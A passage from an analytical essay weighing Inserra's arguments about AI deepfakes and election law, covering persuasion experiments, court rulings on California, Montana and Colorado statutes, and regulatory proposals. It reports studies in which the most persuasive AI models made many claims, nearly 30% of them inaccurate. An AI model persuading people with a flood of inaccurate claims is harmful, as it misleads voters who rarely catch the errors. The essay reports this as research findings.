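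Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger *Science* study found that interaction did increase persuasion, but that tailoring added less than half a point. The results on tailoring support Simon and Altay, who doubted that AI would make personalised propaganda much more powerful.

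The models were most persuasive when they made many factual-sounding claims. Models instructed to use facts and evidence did better than models that told stories or appealed to people's moral values. In the most persuasive configurations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Yet when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and a ban on deliberate lying would leave most of the models' persuasive power intact.

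### The 2026 follow-up

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with people who argue professionally or competitively. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. When the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write messages of human length, it tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much AI can say in a few minutes.

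The participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. A speaker's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the speaker had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that people are good at spotting false news. The most likely explanation is that one dubious headline is easier to judge than the roughly 37 claims the unrestricted AI made in 15 minutes.

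In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 re-rated their opinions, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. It is impressive that one chat still shifted opinions by about two points after ten months, but a campaign that talked to voters in January would have lost most of its effect by November unless it kept talking to them.

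Behaviour is harder to predict. In the same project, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group that had chatted about something non-political, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions and give money, but its effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated. We therefore can't infer votes from the attitude scores.

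### Why a chat differs from a deepfake

These findings don't refute what Inserra says about deepfakes. Participants in these experiments spent around ten minutes with a chatbot that answered their objections, while someone scrolling through a feed might give a video five seconds. The chatbot's arguments can persuade even people who know that a machine wrote them, whereas a deepfake serves as evidence that something happened and loses most of its force once people learn that it didn't. But a fake can reach millions of people in a day without anyone agreeing to a conversation.

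In Lin's experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, a site run by the journal's publisher. In the 2026 experiments, nobody told participants whether their partner was human, and AI was still effective. Those conditions are closer to those of a covert campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, but they also caution that few people outside a paid survey will sit through 14 minutes of political argument.

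The experiments count against the broader claim that AI brings nothing new to persuasion. Someone who shares Inserra's view of speech may not object, since a chatbot that persuades people with accurate facts is doing what campaigners are supposed to do. The worry is about the chatbot's inaccurate claims and who decides which side it takes.

### Doubt as a harm

A fake can also do damage without changing votes, by making people doubt what is real. Simon and Altay accept that the liar's dividend is a real risk, and cite 2023 research by Schiff and colleagues as limited evidence that politicians can benefit from falsely calling something fake. They doubt that AI adds much to this risk, because politicians have always denied embarrassing facts and their supporters have always been willing to believe the denials.

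That is true of most scandals, but recordings used to be the exception. A politician caught on tape had few good excuses before voice cloning, but can now easily claim that the recording is fake. Journalists can often check a clip against other footage and witnesses, but they can do much less to verify a secret recording of two people in a room.

Weikman and colleagues found that people in Germany rated all types of media as less credible after watching a short deepfake and being told it was fake. Simon and Altay point out that the experiment was small and had no follow-up, so the effect may have worn off within days. They also expect that people who distrust unfamiliar content will rely more on sources they already know, which would help established news organisations.

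This complicates Inserra's hope that people will adapt to AI as they did to Photoshop. People already doubt too much true news, and if they adapt by doubting everything, liars benefit. Inserra himself warns in his 2025 paper that teaching people to be vigilant can make them unhealthily sceptical of trustworthy sources, and that such sceptics tend to engage with misinformation more.

Warnings about AI may add to the distrust. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* that voters who keep hearing that AI can corrupt an election may doubt the result even when AI played no part in it. They cite a survey by Yan and colleagues in which four out of five respondents worried about AI and election misinformation, and people who followed more news about AI worried more. The survey can't establish which came first, since worried people may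 also seek out such news.

Simon and Altay nevertheless concede that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. Inserra does not concede this, because he counts government restrictions on speech among the harms of overreacting.

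## Whether panic leads to laws that restrict speech

Inserra claims that fear of false content leads to laws against lawful speech. He cites history and a few recent American cases, and the cases are much better evidence than the history.

### An old pattern of alarm

The historical argument comes largely from Jacob Mchangama, a free speech advocate who wrote *Free Speech: A History from Socrates to Social Media*. Mchangama contrasts ancient Athens, where every male citizen could speak on politics, with Rome, where only the elite could speak in the assemblies. The Roman statesman Cicero blamed the fall of Athens on assemblies where ignorant men decided policy. Mchangama thinks nobody has settled the conflict between these two ideas of free speech.

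Inserra also takes the idea of elite panic from this history. During an upheaval, the people who run leading institutions fear that the public will panic and cause disorder, and they use that fear to justify more control. New media set off elite panic because they let more people speak. In his 2025 Cato Institute paper, Inserra writes that heresy, seditious libel and propaganda were earlier names for what officials now call misinformation.

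His examples involving faked images are more modest. Inserra told the Arizona legislators that "fake Taft pictures" frustrated President William Howard Taft in 1911. Taft's attorney general demanded that people stop making them, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed a law against fake photographs. When Adobe introduced Photoshop in 1990, experts and media organisations worried that nobody could trust a photograph again, but people got used to edited photographs over time.

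These two examples don't show that panic leads to restrictive laws. Lodge only proposed one, and Inserra mentions no law resulting from the alarm over Photoshop. If anything, the examples suggest that people can worry about faked pictures for a while and then stop, without passing laws. The many state laws passed since 2019 would then break with that pattern.

A list of past panics is also a biased sample, because people only call an alarm a panic once they have decided it was wrong. Inserra mentions that people blamed sensational newspapers for pushing the United States towards war with Spain. If they were right, some alarm about the popular press was justified. An estimate of how often such fears are unfounded would have to include the justified ones too.

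Panic may also be only one motive for a law. Inserra concedes that some policymakers sincerely worry about harm, and adds that each party gains by calling its opponents liars and would like to silence them. A politician who dislikes being mocked has a reason to support a deepfake law, whatever she thinks deepfakes do to voters. Evidence that deepfakes are mostly harmless won't change her mind, though it might reassure a legislator who fears them.

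### The Harris video and AB 2839

The main legal case Inserra discusses began with a parody video. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", published an altered Kamala Harris campaign ad in which a copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk shared the video the same day, and his post got over 100 million views. Two days later Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal".

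On 17 September Newsom signed two bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing election material with digitally made or altered content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes of candidates that were likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of officials or voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. It began 120 days before an election and, for some content, continued until 60 days after. Anyone who saw a prohibited fake could sue for damages.

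Parody was legal only if a label stayed on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the video's largest text. A label that size would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the state must show that it has a compelling interest and chose the least restrictive way to serve it. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Mendez accepted that California had a valid interest in honest elections. But he called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and thought the state could rely on rebuttals and on existing law, such as defamation and privacy claims.

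Mendez reached a final decision on 29 August 2025, in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). By then the satirical website the Babylon Bee and the blogger Kelly Chang Rickert had joined the case. Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look worse but allowed fakes that made the candidate look better. He also found it too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might win over some viewers and repel others, so nobody could say whether it harmed the candidate's prospects. When he asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, she took no position.

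Inserra's best evidence is that a governor objected to a joke about a leading member of his own party and, about seven weeks later, signed a law that could have punished it.

But Mendez did not agree with Inserra that the fear was overblown. He found that political deepfakes "pose a risk to election integrity", and he accepted testimony from California's expert that they can influence voters' choices and keep some people from voting. His conclusion is more confident than the research on persuasion supports. It also means that the case against AB 2839 doesn't depend on deepfakes being harmless, so someone can agree with Inserra about the law while disagreeing with him about the danger.

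Mendez found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional but barred California only from enforcing it against the three plaintiffs, so "struck down" overstates the ruling's effect. Anyone else sued under the law could cite his reasoning, but would still have to go to court to do so.

### Why AB 2655 is a different case

Newsom's other bill, AB 2655, would have required large online platforms to take reports of deceptive election content and remove it. Mendez rejected that law too, but because it conflicted with Section 230 rather than on free speech grounds, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). Section 230 is a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

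California appealed, and in January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Musk's company X replied that Section 230 settles the matter, while Kohls, the Babylon Bee and the video site Rumble argued that the law also violates the First Amendment. Mendez's decision on AB 2655 does little to settle whether a state may make platforms remove deepfakes, because Congress could change Section 230.

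### California's defence

The state's lawyers made a better case for AB 2839 than Inserra's account of it suggests. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argues that the law left most parody alone. The lawyers reasoned that viewers of *Saturday Night Live* don't think they are watching the real president, so a sketch does not pass as an "authentic record" and needs no label. The law applied only to people who acted knowingly and with malice, and a plaintiff had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. The lawyers also denied that California would become an arbiter of truth, since the only falsehoods the law covered were recordings of things that indisputably never happened.

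That last point is a good reply to Inserra's complaint about vague definitions, but the law's requirement of harm was vaguer than its definition of a fake, because a jury could only guess whether a video was likely to harm a candidate's prospects. If California had dropped that requirement, the law would have been clearer and no longer biased against hostile fakes, but the ban would also have been much broader, covering every flattering fake.

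The defence was weakest on parody. A cloned voice can be both convincing and funny, and California had earlier told the court that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real one. Some of the defence's evidence of harm was also thin. One exhibit was a fake video of Biden announcing a third world war, and as evidence that it caused confusion, the memorandum cited the fact that at least one viewer had asked whether it was real.

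The lawyers also argued that rebuttals come too late, because deepfakes spread quickly, often through private messages, and continue to influence people who know they are fake. Mendez replied that tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, already work on a large scale. That is true for public posts, but these tools can't correct messages in encrypted groups or phone calls such as the New Hampshire robocall.

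### Florida

Inserra pairs California with Florida, a state run by Republicans. In 2024 Floridians voted on whether to add a right to abortion to the state constitution, and supporters ran a television ad saying that a woman could die if refused an abortion. The state's Department of Health threatened the stations that showed the ad, calling it a "sanitary nuisance". A judge stopped the department, writing that the state could not excuse censorship by declaring the speech false.

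The Florida case is an example of the other motive, in which officials call a claim false because they want to defeat it. It can't be an example of panic over technology, since the ad had nothing to do with AI and television isn't a new medium. The case also complicates Inserra's preference for existing law, because the department could threaten broadcasters on public health grounds without a new statute on misinformation.

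### From bans to labels

By June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, and 28 of those laws were based on disclosure. So whether Inserra's objection applies to disclosure labels matters more than whether it applies to bans.

Inserra thinks panic leads to laws that restrict speech. He told the Arizona committee that definitions of AI are so broad that a labelling rule could cover minor editing, and that viewers might then distrust everything with a label. He also said a label can ruin satire. Mendez agreed about satire, writing that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

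Montana's law shows how a labelling rule can go wrong. It required disclosures on deepfake campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). A political group run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, mailed flyers with doctored photographs of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. Three of the candidates filed complaints. The state's commissioner of political practices dismissed them on 20 August 2026 because the flyers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

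Bartel's group had already sued, and on 16 September Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The law covered only media intended to injure a candidate or party, so it discriminated by viewpoint, as AB 2839 had. Her order protects only Bartel and his group, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page that tracks the case. Everyone else in Montana still had to follow the law before the midterms.

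A legislature could fix the problem Watters identified by requiring the same label on flattering and hostile content, but that would not fix the problem with a 2024 Colorado law, which prescribes the exact words of the disclaimer. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Trace Mitchell and Adam Thierer describe what they call the law's first use. The Independence Institute, a libertarian group, posted an AI-made video mocking a tax measure that state senator Cathy Kipp had helped put on the ballot. The video showed Kipp as a cashier who keeps a customer's change "for the kids". A caption said that the video was AI-generated, but not in the words the law requires.

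Kipp, who had sponsored the deepfake law, filed a complaint on 5 August 2026. The attorney general's office pursued it, arguing that the clip was not parody because the Independence Institute "is not Saturday Night Live". A hearing officer rejected the complaint on 19 November, more than two weeks after the election. The official disclaimer would also have been misleading, since it states that the content falsely appears to be authentic, and hardly anyone would believe that a senator had become a cashier. Mitchell and Thierer oppose such laws, but the facts they report still reflect badly on Colorado. Although the group won the case, it was under investigation over a joke for the last three months of the campaign.

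The case for labels is much stronger when a campaign pays for the ad. In his 2024 order, Mendez wrote that narrower labelling rules might be constitutional, and he left in force a rule that required audio recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes. He rejected that rule too in 2025, partly because it singled out candidates. But he also complained that California required labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes, which is a weak argument against labelling the harmful ones.

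Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, write that courts have generally accepted disclosure requirements more readily than bans. American campaigns already have to say who paid for many of their ads, and a line disclosing the use of AI would add little burden. Most of the AI ads that researchers tracked in 2026 had no such line. Inserra's objection is weak when applied to a party committee's attack ad, though it is strong for a comedian's video.

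### Coin flips and door locks

Inserra was one of several witnesses at the Arizona hearing. The first was Di Cooke, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. She said that in some studies, people were about as accurate as a coin flip at telling real images from synthetic ones, according to MacDonald-Evoy (2025), in *Arizona lawmakers consider election threats posed by AI*. She wanted the state to require a watermark or digital identifier on all AI-made content, not only in election years. She acknowledged that criminals would get around the requirement, but said people still lock their doors even though a professional thief can pick the lock.

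The comparison suits watermarks better than labels. If an AI tool marks everything it makes, a forger has to remove the mark or find another tool, much as a thief has to pick a lock. A law that tells people to add a label themselves creates no such obstacle, because the people who worry Cooke will not obey it, even though honest satirists will.

The coin-flip result seriously weakens the hope that voters will learn to spot fakes by eye. It matters less for voters who check where an image came from, which they can't do in a test that shows pictures in isolation.

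The hearing produced little evidence of danger to elections. When the chairman asked how deepfakes could threaten election integrity, Cooke suggested "fake digital voters", then noted that they could not meet Arizona's requirements for voting. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, talked mainly about superintelligence and human extinction. Robert Epstein, a psychologist, claimed that Google had shifted millions of votes to Biden in 2020, although MacDonald-Evoy notes that Epstein's studies have used small samples. Even so, a Republican who usually opposes regulation said it might be needed, and a Democrat planned to look into a disclosure bill.

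### What Inserra would do instead

Inserra favors relying on existing laws. He also wants schools to teach children about AI and officials to make sure people know how, where and when to vote. He expects companies to label AI content voluntarily, through their own rules and shared standards that record where a file came from.

Teaching people how to vote is the most promising of these, because it works even on voters who can't recognise a fake. Someone who knows that voting in a primary doesn't use up a vote in November has no reason to obey a robocall, however good the imitation is. But that knowledge doesn't help against a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.

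Voluntary labels share one of the faults that Inserra finds in compulsory ones. If viewers distrust anything labeled as AI, they will distrust it no matter who required the label. The advantage of voluntary labels is that satirists who dislike one company's policy can use another company, although fraudsters can do the same.

Existing law is the least reliable part of the plan. Like Inserra, Gardner and Cleland dislike laws aimed at AI, but they point out that some states have only general fraud laws not written for elections, and that many political lies are legal. In 2025 a federal appeals court overturned a prominent conviction for deceiving voters because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy. Clarifying that the law covers AI would not have rebutted Steven Kramer's defence either, because his lawyers' main arguments did not depend on AI.

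Gardner and Cleland would fill such gaps with new laws against specific kinds of deception, whether or not they involve AI. The laws would cover lies about when and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or election officials, invented endorsements, and hiding who paid for a message. Prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive voters or stop them from voting. The laws would apply only shortly before an election and mainly to campaigns, committees and paid consultants, and they would protect parody and news. Mendez also suggested that California could restrict false statements about the time, place or manner of voting.

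Their closest model is a 2019 Texas law that covers only fabricated videos of real people, made to deceive and to hurt a candidate or sway the result, and distributed within 30 days of an election. The law is still in force, but it has not faced a challenge like the one in California, and a Texas appeals court struck down a broader provision of the same statute. The law is also too narrow to cover a robocall, because it applies only to video.

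Inserra's last proposal extends beyond deepfakes. He wants Congress to stop nearly all federal funding for research and programmes against misinformation. By one estimate he cites, this funding came to $267 million in grants between the 2021 and 2024 fiscal years. He objects that officials who fund such work are taking sides in political arguments, and some of the grants he lists do look partisan. But his own case that the fears are exaggerated depends on research into the effects of misinformation, and his plans for AI literacy need research into what people can learn. Without federal funding, private funders would have to pay for both kinds of research.
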